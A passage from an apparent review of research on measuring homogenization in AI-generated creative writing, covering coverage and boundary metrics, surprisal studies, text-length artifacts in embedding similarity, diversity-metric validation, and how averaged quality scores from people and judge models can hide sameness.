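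This follows from the formula. Suppose each topic is one cluster and λ is one half. For the narrow set, KL(Q‖R) is 0.29 and KL(P‖R) is 0.14. For the off-target set, the two values are reversed. The same happens at all the other points, so the two curves are mirror images with equal areas.

Le Bronnec and colleagues instead adapt two measures from research on generated images. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the region of human texts, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the region of the model's texts. Ideally, the narrow set would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the off-target set would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The researchers estimate each region by drawing a ball around every text in the set, just large enough to reach that text's fourth-nearest neighbor in the set. In their tests, chat versions of Llama 2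 and Mistral had higher precision and lower recall than the versions without post-training. This resembles the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured.

These estimates can be wrong. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found with images that precision and recall could fail to show that two distributions were identical and were sensitive to outliers. If a model produces a single outlying text, the ball around it is very large, which can make the model seem to reach human texts that are far from anything it wrote. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) applied such measures to text and found that they ranked sampling settings in the opposite order from the one expected from earlier research.

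Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of these measures in simple artificial cases, and every measure failed many of the tests. They conclude that none of the measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that the results depend on the amount of data. A recall of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a second group of people would score.

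### A second group of people as the yardstick

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, randomly split the human responses to a task into two equal samples. One is the reference sample, which represents the range of human responses. They hold out the other and test it in the same way as an equally large set of model outputs.

They embed all the texts and keep enough directions to account for 90% of the variance in the reference sample. For each reference response, they measure the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbor in that sample. The median of these distances becomes the radius ε. Two responses count as close if they are no more than ε apart, so a stray text no longer gets a larger ball than the others. If H is the reference sample, M is the set of model outputs, and d is the distance from a text to the nearest member of a set,

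coverage = (number of h in H with d(h, M) ≤ ε) / (number of texts in H)

in-boundary rate = (number of m in M with d(m, H) ≤ ε) / (number of texts in M)

The paper illustrates coverage and the in-boundary rate with uses for a rope. Suppose four people answer "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt", and a model answers "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both human answers about lassos, and its second matches the swing. None of its answers is close to the belt, so three of the four human answers are covered and coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

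Yang and colleagues used three tasks. For the Alternate Uses Task, they had 4,000 uses for a rope suggested by people. For the Divergent Association Task, they had word lists from 1,000 people and treated each list as one response. For the third task, they had 4,000 pieces of Harry Potter fanfiction from Archive of Our Own, each 200 to 250 words long. They randomly split each collection in half, used one half as the reference sample, and averaged the results over 50 such splits. They tested two versions of Qwen2.5, two Mistral models, and Llama 3.1 8B, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

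| | Uses for a rope | Word lists | Fanfiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage, average of all models | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.467 |
| Coverage, held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
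| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

On average, the models reached about half as much of the human range as the held-out people did, or somewhat less. Nearly everything the models wrote was close to something a person had written, as in Parikh's census. At the low temperature, for example, almost all of the smaller Qwen model's 2,000 answers for the rope were close to a human answer (an in-boundary rate of 0.996), but together they came close to fewer than a tenth of the human answers (a coverage of 0.095).

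A higher temperature raised coverage on all three tasks and lowered the in-boundary rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that outputs outside the boundary may be less useful. But about one in ten held-out human responses also fell outside it, and such answers may still be good, as the lash for the rope shows. Even at the higher temperature, the models' average in-boundary rate stayed above the human rate, which may be a sign of excessive caution.

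The spread of a model's outputs only partly predicted their coverage. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between spread and coverage was 0.69 for the rope, 0.66 for the word lists and 0.35 for fanfiction.

### Ten times as many outputs

These figures compare one model with many people, as does the larger of Davey and colleagues' two comparisons. Pooling models makes the comparison fairer. When Yang and colleagues drew the same total number of outputs from all ten combinations of model and temperature, coverage was 0.561 for the rope, 0.676 for the word lists and 0.544 for fanfiction. Pooled coverage was higher than the average single model's, but it exceeded the best single model's only on the word lists, by just 0.010.

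With all the outputs kept, the pool had ten times as many texts as the human sample, but its coverage was still only 84%, 89% and 79% of the human level on the three tasks. Each additional model covered fewer new human responses than the one before. The five models come from only three developers, so a wider selection might add more.

Coverage rises with the number of texts for people as well as for models. With 200 uses for a rope instead of 2,000, held-out people covered 0.631 of the reference sample and the best model covered 0.327. A coverage figure therefore means little without the sample size and the human result for that size.

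### The middle and the edge

The average could be low because a model misses human responses across the whole range or because it misses mainly the unusual ones. To tell which, Yang and colleagues ranked the reference responses from central to peripheral and divided the ranking into ten equal groups. The ranking combines each response's distance from its nearest neighbors and from the center of the sample with a standard outlier score.

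Peripheral responses are harder for anyone to reach because they have few neighbors. Held-out people covered 62% to 67% of the outermost three groups, compared with almost 90% overall. The best model for each task covered 27% of those groups for the rope task, 15% for the word lists and 26% for fanfiction. In all 50 random divisions, it covered less than the held-out people did.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models disproportionately reach the center of the range of human writing, but their results for smaller samples complicate this conclusion. The following figures are the best model's coverage divided by that of an equally large human sample.

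| | Uses for a rope | Word lists | Fanfiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample, all responses | 0.699 | 0.745 | 0.624 |
| Full sample, outermost 30% | 0.407 | 0.237 | 0.413 |
| A tenth of the sample, all responses | 0.518 | 0.755 | 0.535 |
| A tenth of the sample, outermost 30% | 0.507 | 0.325 | 0.613 |

For the word lists, the model did much worse at the edge than over the whole range at both sample sizes. For the rope and fanfiction tasks, it did much worse at the edge only with larger samples. With a tenth of the sample, it did no worse at the edge for the rope and better there for fanfiction.

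Repetition alone could produce that pattern. Suppose a single new human text has a 1% chance of landing close to a given central story and a 0.05% chance of landing close to a given peripheral one. The chance that at least one of n texts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 2,000 texts, people would reach nearly all of the central stories and 63% of the peripheral ones. Suppose a model draws from the same range but repeats itself so much that its 2,000 texts cover only as much as 200 human texts would. It would reach 87% of the central stories and 10% of the peripheral ones. The shortfall would be far larger for peripheral stories, even though the model is not biased toward central ones.

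The word lists are therefore strong evidence that model output tends toward the middle of the human range. In the rope and fanfiction results, this tendency is hard to distinguish from repetition. In practice, either tendency keeps models from producing the unusual responses that some people give.

"Central" also describes only a text's position among the embeddings. A central story could still have uncommon details, such as a lighthouse keeper.

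### Crossovers, fragments and familiar names

An advantage of coverage is that researchers can read the texts a model missed. Yang and colleagues did this for the model that performed best on fanfiction, the smaller Qwen model at the higher temperature. In one split of the data, its 2,000 stories missed 915 of the 2,000 reference passages.

| | Reached | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Names a Harry Potter character | 89.1% | 59.6% |
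| Names a place from the books | 37.2% | 17.5% |
| Includes characters from outside Harry Potter | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| Average share of text that is dialogue | 31.7% | 25.3% |
| Average share of sentences that are fragments | 26.4% | 33.7% |
| Has a romance between a man and a woman | 32.0% | 25.7% |
| Has a romance between two men | 32.7% | 35.7% |

The model was best at reaching passages with familiar names and places. Romance was about equally common in the passages that models reached and those they didn't. For all five models, romances between a man and a woman were more common in the passages they reached, and the difference was significant for four. The difference for romances between two men could easily be due to chance.

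Some of these differences may arise because the models were asked to write a complete story, while the human passages were written for other fans, who may not need the setting explained or the plot resolved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could partly explain the fragments and open endings. Crossovers with other fictional worlds may also be hard for another fan to match by chance. Separating the passages that the held-out fans reached from those they did not would show which of these gaps are specific to the model.

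A passage that counts as reached may also have little in common with its match. Two people and two judge models compared 600 pairs of responses without knowing which came from a model. For the rope, they judged 77% of the reached human answers clearly similar in use to the model's closest answer, compared with 23% of the missed ones. For fanfiction, only 32% of the reached passages clearly shared an event with the model's closest story, and 52% shared a theme. Even among the closest human passages, only 42% clearly shared an event. Coverage is thus a reasonable measure for short ideas but a loose one for stories, and it may overstate the models' reach in fanfiction.

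### Choosing the radius

A human response counts as reached more easily when the radius is larger. Yang and colleagues used the median distance to the 15th neighbor, but the data don't determine a correct radius, so they also tried smaller and larger ones. The table gives the models' average coverage as a share of human coverage.

| Percentile used for the radius | Uses for a rope | Word lists | Fanfiction |
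|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.355 |
| 50th (main analysis) | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.527 |
| 75th | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.700 |
| 90th | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

The models reach less than people do at every radius, but the share varies from a fifth to three quarters depending on how close a text must be to count as reached. Replacing the embedding model changed the share less. With two alternative models, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.39 for the rope, 0.42 to 0.50 for the word lists and 0.58 to 0.59 for fanfiction.

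The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All five are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from families that are now old, and none is a leading commercial system. Size made no consistent difference to coverage within the families tested, but that is too little evidence to predict the coverage of a current leading model.

### A professional writer's next sentence

Another way to measure distance from human writing is to ask how well a model could have predicted it. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, did this with short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 2010 and 2019 and with stories that skilled writers had produced in workshops. At each point in a story, a model received everything so far and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The model then scored both versions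 by their average surprisal,

surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | the story so far and the earlier tokens)

where each of the n tokens tᵢ is a word or part of a word. Across 28 models, the author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising as the model's own.

The average surprisal of a model's own continuations measures how varied they are, since a model with many likely continuations can't give any of them a high probability. The surprisal of the author's sentence also rises when the author's choices differ from the model's, so the ratio between the two doesn't show that people are two to four times as unpredictable. Even if people and a model were equally varied, the human text would have a higher average surprisal under the model whenever the two tended to use different words.

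Sui addressed this problem by having a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the human sentences and the continuations by four other models. The human sentences were still more surprising, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16. Most of the original gap therefore came from having each model score its own writing.

A second measure held up better. It compares how likely each token is with and without the preceding story:

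context dependence = (1/n) × Σ [ln P(tᵢ | story so far, earlier tokens) − ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens)]

For the *New Yorker* stories, the separate model's median score was 1.31 for the authors' sentences and between 1.73 and 1.93 for the four models' continuations. This means that knowing the story so far typically made each token about 3.7 times as likely in an author's sentence and between 5.6 and 6.9 times as likely in a model's continuation. The workshop stories showed the same difference. The models' continuations followed more closely from the earlier text than the authors' sentences, which more often introduced something the story had not prepared the reader for.

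The original self-scored results are still useful for comparing versions of one model. In 18 of 22 comparisons, a model's own continuations became significantly more predictable to it after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small were exceptions, so this loss of variety isn't inevitable.

Sui's results apply to single sentences in fairly short stories, as the study excluded stories longer than 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). They also don't measure how much human writing varies at a given point in a story, because each story has only one author and one next sentence. Measuring that would require many writers to continue the same story.

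## What similarity scores pick up besides ideas

Many studies of homogenization rely on the average cosine similarity of embeddings. This average can rise because texts express more similar ideas, which is how researchers usually interpret it, but also because the texts are longer or share a topic.

In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments had changed much less. A few months later, Liu and Shu showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) that most of this difference came from comment length. Liu has since rewritten the original paper as *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), which finds no narrowing specific to conservatives in the same six million comments.

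### Comments that got shorter

The comments come from two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users can label themselves as left or right. Liu calculated the mean pairwise similarity of each group's comments for every month from 2019 to 2025, fitted a trend line to the months before December 2022, and checked whether later months departed from it. In r/AskConservatives, the similarity of right-wing users' comments ended up 0.0081 above the earlier trend.

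Those users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then their length stabilized. Similarity fell while the comments were getting shorter and leveled off when their length did. The trend line kept falling, however, so the flat similarity scores in the months after ChatGPT's release were above it and looked like a rise.

The formula for the average shows how length can have this effect. If m is the average of n embeddings that each have length 1, the mean pairwise similarity is

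s̄ = (n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

For thousands of comments, this is almost exactly ‖m‖², the squared length of the average embedding. Anything that pushes all the embeddings in the same direction makes their average longer and raises the score. Suppose that a component common to all the texts accounts for a share c of each embedding's squared length. Then

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = c + (1 − c) × rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the similarity of what is left of texts i and j without the common component. If c is 0.92 and the remainders are unrelated, the two texts have a similarity of 0.92. Raising c to 0.93 adds 0.01. For a change in the remainders to add as much, their similarity would have to rise from 0 to 0.125.

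These numbers are realistic for Liu's study. Liu's encoder, the model that produces embeddings, was DeBERTa, a language model never trained to compare sentences. Two random comments had an average similarity of 0.924, and a single direction accounted for 99.9% of that average. Longer comments tend to lie closer to this direction, so they look more alike whatever they are about.

Liu and Shu tested the effect of length by cutting 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Under DeBERTa, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That rise is eight times the effect Liu had reported.

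They also tried BGE and mpnet, two encoders trained to recognize sentences with similar meanings. Similarity rose even more with BGE, from 0.452 to 0.612, but with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no consistent trend. Training an encoder for this purpose therefore doesn't always prevent the problem.

### A placebo with the same lengths

Cutting a comment also removes some of what it says, so the truncation test doesn't fully separate length from content. Liu and Shu also ran a placebo test, which keeps the lengths of the texts in each group and month but replaces the texts themselves. Anyone who already has the embeddings can run it as follows:

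1. Sort the texts from all groups and months into narrow bands by word count. In the Reddit study, each band ended at about 1.4 times the length at which it began.
2. Replace each text with a random one from the same band, regardless of who wrote it or when.
3. Calculate the mean pairwise similarity of the replacements for every group and month.
4. Run the study's statistical analysis on these new figures.
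5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (the Reddit study used 50 repetitions) and compare the average result with the real one.

The replacements come from both political camps and all seven years, so a real change in what conservatives wrote after 2022 should disappear in the placebo. In Liu and Shu's sample, the shift after ChatGPT's release was 0.0089 larger for conservatives than for liberals. In the placebo it was 0.0072 larger, or 81% of the original difference. The difference was statistically significant in 58% of the placebo runs.

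Short comments may also differ from long ones in content, perhaps because more of them are quick replies, and the placebo counts any such difference as an effect of length. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another simulation in which they drew at random from 8,000 long comments and cut the draws to match the comment lengths in each group and month. The simulation still reproduced 78% of the difference, even though all groups and months drew on the same material.

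To correct for length, they sorted the comments into five length bands, calculated similarity within each band, and averaged the results. The difference between the camps was no longer significant with any of the three encoders. With mpnet and all six million comments, it was zero to two decimal places.

The statistical test was also too lenient. In simulations where nothing changed, not even length, it found a significant effect in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

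The same problem can arise when texts get longer. On two technical question-and-answer sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity measured with DeBERTa jumped after ChatGPT's release by about 1.6 times its usual monthly variation. But answers had also grown by 6 and 15 words on average, and the placebo jumped by even more than the real series. Longer texts don't always score as more similar, though. With mpnet, similarity fell as answers got longer, up to about 40 words.

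Shared topics also make texts more similar, and a length placebo doesn't detect this effect. Liu and Shu selected 30 political events in advance and found that comments in different threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, but the rise was gone by the sixth week. Comments within the same thread did not become more alike, so the rise came from the week's dominant topic. The largest jump in r/AskALiberal came in the week of October 7, 2023, and someone comparing the years before and after ChatGPT could easily attribute such jumps to AI. Studies of fiction can avoid much of this problem by comparing only stories written for the same prompt.

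### Which of 31 studies are exposed

Liu and Shu then found 31 other studies that measured homogenization or diversity with embeddings. They rated each study's risk of the same problem based on its encoder, its design and how it handled length. The table shows how many they rated as medium risk or higher.

| Type of encoder | Studies comparing groups | Studies comparing periods |
|---|---|---|
| General language model, such as DeBERTa | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
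| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Encoder trained to compare sentences | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Text length can affect similarity scores, and the typical length of texts often changes over time. This could distort the results of half of the 12 studies that compare periods, including Patel and colleagues' study of models released over three years and an early version of Moon and colleagues' comparison of admissions essays before and after ChatGPT. None of the 12 appears to adjust its similarity scores for length.

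These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and four rest on incomplete information. A study with a high rating isn't necessarily wrong, since only its data can show whether length affected the result. The zeros in the middle column may also understate the risk. BGE, an encoder trained to compare sentences, was very sensitive to length in the truncation test. A study that uses such an encoder to compare short human texts with long AI texts could still get misleading results unless it also compares them at equal lengths, as Davey and colleagues did in one of their checks.

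### A correction that reverses a real effect

A common remedy for a large shared component is centering, which means subtracting the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding. Researchers often then renormalize, rescaling each result to length 1 so that they can use cosine similarity again, but this rescaling can reverse a real difference.

Liu and Shu showed this with the 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which writers who received an idea from GPT-4 wrote more similar stories. With the ordinary embeddings, one AI idea still raised similarity by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations under all three encoders. After Liu and Shu centered and renormalized the embeddings, the effect became negative (−0.39 with BGE, −0.30 with DeBERTa and −0.23 with mpnet), so the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied than the unaided ones.

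The reversal happens because AI-assisted stories were closer to the average of all the stories. Suppose two AI-assisted stories lie 0.1 from that average in opposite directions, and two unaided stories lie 0.5 from it in directions 60 degrees apart. The AI-assisted stories are then 0.2 apart and the unaided ones 0.5 apart. Rescaling all four distances from the average to 1 gives the AI-assisted pair a cosine similarity of −1 and the unaided pair one of 0.5, so the closer pair looks more different.

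Centering alone doesn't change the distances between embeddings, because it subtracts the same vector from each one. The researchers recovered the original effect, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations, when they measured each story's squared distance from its own group's average without renormalizing.

The AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer than the others. With length controlled, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06), so length may explain part of Doshi and Hauser's result, at least with an encoder this sensitive to length.

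Liu and Shu recommend that studies like these report how similar two random texts are and how much of the score comes from a single direction. They also recommend using an encoder trained to compare sentences, comparing texts of similar length, and publishing the length placebo next to the main result. Researchers should then repeat the analysis with other encoders and other starting dates, and run it on artificial data with no effect to measure its false positive rate. Liu's original result had held up under several statistical designs, but all of them used the same faulty measurements.

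### Different words for the same answer

Even when texts are the same length, a measure may respond to how they are worded instead of what they say. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call these two properties form and content. In their example, someone arrives late and asks what happened in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies, which includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", varies in both wording and meaning. In another set, replies such as "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" use different words to give the same answer.

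To test whether measures could tell such sets apart, the researchers asked crowd workers to write five responses with different content, then choose one and rephrase it five times. The three tasks were writing the last sentence of a story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a phrase from its first three words. Each task had 100 sets with varied content and 100 with rephrasings. The table shows how well three measures' scores correlated with the type of set. A perfect measure would have a correlation of about 0.87, because the sets come in only two types.

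| | Story endings | Replies | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than distinct-n, which counts repeated runs of words, but worse than people, who were nearly perfect on story endings.

In a second test, models wrote the responses at different temperatures. Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91) than people's ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form. The results support this only modestly, because the gap is small and people's ratings are noisier than a formula. The conclusion is consistent with Thennal D K and Hatzel's finding that higher temperatures had little effect on how similar stories were.

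Form and content can also change differently over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, between 2019 and mid-2026. The literal text of the code became more alike, but embeddings gave no evidence that the contestants' approaches had converged. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found the reverse in admissions essays, where meanings converged but vocabulary did not.

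### Testing the measures

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 measures on sets of four sentences. All the sentences in a set had to use the same words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". Some sets were sensible, and others were nonsensical or had their words scrambled. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and a measure counted as correct if it agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. On a sample of sensible sets, GPT-4o's choices agreed with those of five trained people 80.6% of the time. For sentences by GPT-4 Turbo, the measures were correct this often:

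| | Sensible sentences | Nonsensical or scrambled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Average cosine similarity | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Self-BLEU did much worse on the poor sentences than guessing, which would be correct half the time. Scrambling breaks up repeated phrases, which raises diversity scores based on phrase counts. The embedding measures were more reliable, but on average they too gave nonsensical sentences higher diversity scores than sensible ones. A rise in measured diversity at a high temperature could therefore be partly due to more gibberish.

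Having people sort the answers gives a better reference. Nguyen and colleagues gave three people ten batches of 20 answers to their hypothesis tasks and asked them to group those that expressed the same or a very similar idea. The sorters formed an average of 7.5 groups per batch when people had written the hypotheses alone, and 1.8 when GPT-5.4 had written them all.

Across the ten batches, the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.92 with both the Vendi score and average embedding distance (after a transformation that limits the influence of very distant pairs), but only 0.39 with distinct two-word runs. This is encouraging for embeddings, but there were only ten batches, and the two written by GPT-5.4 alone were far less diverse than the rest. The averages for the other four conditions ranged only from 7.2 to 8.5 groups, so the test is less informative about how well the measures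 detect small differences.

In their benchmark on variety, balance and disparity, Su and colleagues tested finer distinctions in much larger pools, and they recommend against mean pairwise distance. Graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and summarizes its structure, was the best measure overall. For variety, they recommend either the Chamfer distance (the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbor) or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. They also recommend the second measure for disparity, which was the hardest component to measure.

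Each of these measures also misses some differences between collections. If ten stories form five pairs of near-copies, every story has a very close neighbor, so the Chamfer distance is as low as it would be for ten near-copies of one story. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a measure whose basic version adds up the squared lengths of the links in the shortest connecting network and divides by four. Exact copies add links of length zero, so eight identical river metaphors count the same as one. The measure is useful for estimating a collection's range, but it can't show that one image has become dominant.

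The results also depend on the encoder. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one encoder, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. An encoder designed to capture style couldn't detect differences in topic at all.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found that average similarity usually works when a set is small and the differences are large, while Su and colleagues found that it often fails on subtler changes in large pools. None of the three tests used full-length stories, whose plots span many paragraphs.

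### The task decides which differences count

A measure that matches people's judgments on one task could still be wrong for another. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that researchers should first decide what counts as a meaningful difference for the task. They divide requests into eight categories and define meaningful difference separately for each.

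One of their factual examples is "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", which should get the same answer every time, like Dhingra's question about the capital of France. If the task is instead to name one Spanish-speaking country, different correct answers are useful variety. A creative example is "Tell me a riddle". Answers should differ in creative elements such as theme, tone and structure, so rewording the same riddle doesn't make a model's answers meaningfully more diverse.

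Ignoring these distinctions can lead to wrong answers. When the researchers used general methods to increase diversity on questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o gave two different answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong. When the instructions specified the kind of variety appropriate to the task, it gave only one answer.

To check their categories, Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half received the definition for the relevant category and half used their own judgment. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90. The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the votes of those who had used their own judgment.

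| | All tasks | Single correct answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Judge models given the definition | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

The judge models did much better than embeddings on factual questions, perhaps because the embeddings of a one-word answer and a full sentence can differ even when both name the same country. On creative writing, two of the three judge models did worse than embeddings. People also agreed least on creative writing, and each category had only 15 pairs, so the study doesn't show that judge models are better for measuring the diversity of stories.

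Jain and colleagues include setting and tone among the creative elements, whereas Thennal D K and Hatzel told their judges to disregard setting and style. Two stories with the same plot but different settings would count as different in the first study and similar in the second. Neither definition is wrong, but a study has to state which one it uses so that readers can tell what its similarity score means.

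### What to report

A reader needs at least six pieces of information to interpret a claim of homogenization. The examples in the table come from a hypothetical study of people who wrote stories with or without a chatbot.

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One finished story per person, compared with other people's stories for the same prompt; a shared plot counts as similarity, but a shared setting doesn't |
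| Sample size | 100 people in each group, 25 for each of four prompts |
| Length | 310 words on average with the chatbot and 270 without; similarity calculated within length bands, with the result of a length placebo |
| Encoder | Its name and version, the average similarity of two random stories, and the result with a second encoder |
| Null | The typical similarity of two stories that have different plots but the same prompt, given separately for each prompt |
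| Human baseline | The 100 people without the chatbot, who had the same instructions and time limit, and how the researchers checked that they wrote the stories themselves |

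## Whether quality scores hide sameness

Most evaluations of creative writing score the quality of each text and report the average. Because each text is scored on its own, the average cannot show how similar the texts are to each other, however good the raters are. The two pools of metaphors about time had the same average, although eight of the ten metaphors in one pool compared time to a river.

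### A hundred copies of the best story

If q(x) is the quality score of text x, the mean score of a pool of n texts is

Q = (1/n) × Σ q(xᵢ)

A pool's mean quality score averages scores that each depend on one text alone. If x* is the story with the highest score, q(x*), no pool can have a higher mean, and a hundred copies of x* reach that maximum. Replacing one copy with a different story that scores slightly lower reduces the mean. Picking texts to maximize the mean therefore produces copies of x*, unless several stories tie for the highest score.

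The same is true of the median, the share of stories above some threshold, and a model's win rate against a fixed set of opposing texts. Asking raters about originality doesn't help if each rater reads only one story. A rater who reads many stories from one pool may start to mark down stories that resemble earlier ones, but then a story's score also depends on the others the rater has read.

Whether sameness matters depends on who will read the texts. Someone who wants one story loses nothing if a thousand other people receive the same one, but a user who asks for ten ideas can lose a lot if they are all alike. Suppose each idea has a 30% chance of suiting that user. With ten unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. With ten versions of one idea, it is still 30%, yet the mean quality score is the same in both cases.

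A culture's pool of stories is everything people read over many years. A reader's hundredth story about a lighthouse keeper may be less welcome than the first, even if a rater who had read none of the others would score it just as highly. Stories that nobody wrote have no score, so the mean leaves them out too. Writers with AI help could therefore get higher ratings even though their stories were more alike, as happened in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

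### Perfect marks for every model-written story

Average quality scores would hide repetition even if every score were accurate. When a judge model assigns the scores, they may not distinguish between stories at all.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared people's ratings of stories with a judge model's. People had written 100 of the stories, which came from a collection of r/WritingPrompts posts. Models wrote another 100 in response to 100 other prompts from the same collection, with 20 each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without knowing who had written each story, 115 people gave 441 evaluations, each rating 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each quality in a separate request so that its score for one would not affect its score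 for another. The average scores for five of the qualities were as follows:

| | People, human stories | People, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

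People rated the two sets of stories about equally. They rated the model stories significantly higher only on elaboration and authenticity, and neither difference would clearly remain significant after a correction for testing 11 qualities. The judge scored the model stories higher on all 11. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every model story a 5, so those scores can't be used to rank the five models or tell better stories from worse ones. The scores would also have been the same if all 100 stories had been copies of any one of them.

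The judge was not much better at ranking the human stories. Its rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with people's ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human ratings, since each story received only about two evaluations.

Tutone and colleagues also measured how predictable each story's wording was to the judge itself. The judge tended to give stories with more predictable wording higher scores for novelty and originality. A judge of originality should do the opposite, but this pattern may mostly reflect the judge's general tendency to favor model stories. Among the model stories alone, a similar measure of unpredictability had a very weak positive correlation with the judge's scores.

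The finding that people saw little difference in quality also needs some caution. Italian was the native language of 91% of the raters, and the website offered every story in Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who chose Italian compared model-written stories with human stories in a model's wording. The judge's result comes from one open model, and a newer one might use more of the scale.

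The study measured diversity among the sentences within each story, not how alike the 100 model stories were. Stories with more variety by these measures tended to get slightly lower human ratings. The study therefore shows how sameness could escape notice, but not that it did. Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison of stories, which included models of about the same generation, provides the evidence of sameness between stories that this study lacks.

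### Twenty-five readers and one average

A quality score usually hides a second average, taken over readers. Suppose everyone rates story A as 3 out of 5. Half of all readers rate story B as 5 and the other half rate it as 1, and for story C the two halves are reversed. All three stories have an average of 3. A library with two copies of A gives every reader a 3, but a library with B and C can give every reader a 5. If a revision raised A's average to 3.1, A would rank first, and a publisher who relied on the ranking would drop the two stories that readers love. (Readers have to be able to choose, though. If the library handed out B and C at random, the average would still be 3.)

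To study such disagreements, Jiang and colleagues collected far more ratings per answer than is usual. For each of 50 of their Infinity-Chat prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For ten pairs of answers per prompt, 25 people also said which answer they preferred and how strongly, which gave another 12,500 judgments. The readers often disagreed. For some pairs, they divided almost evenly among all the options, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other.

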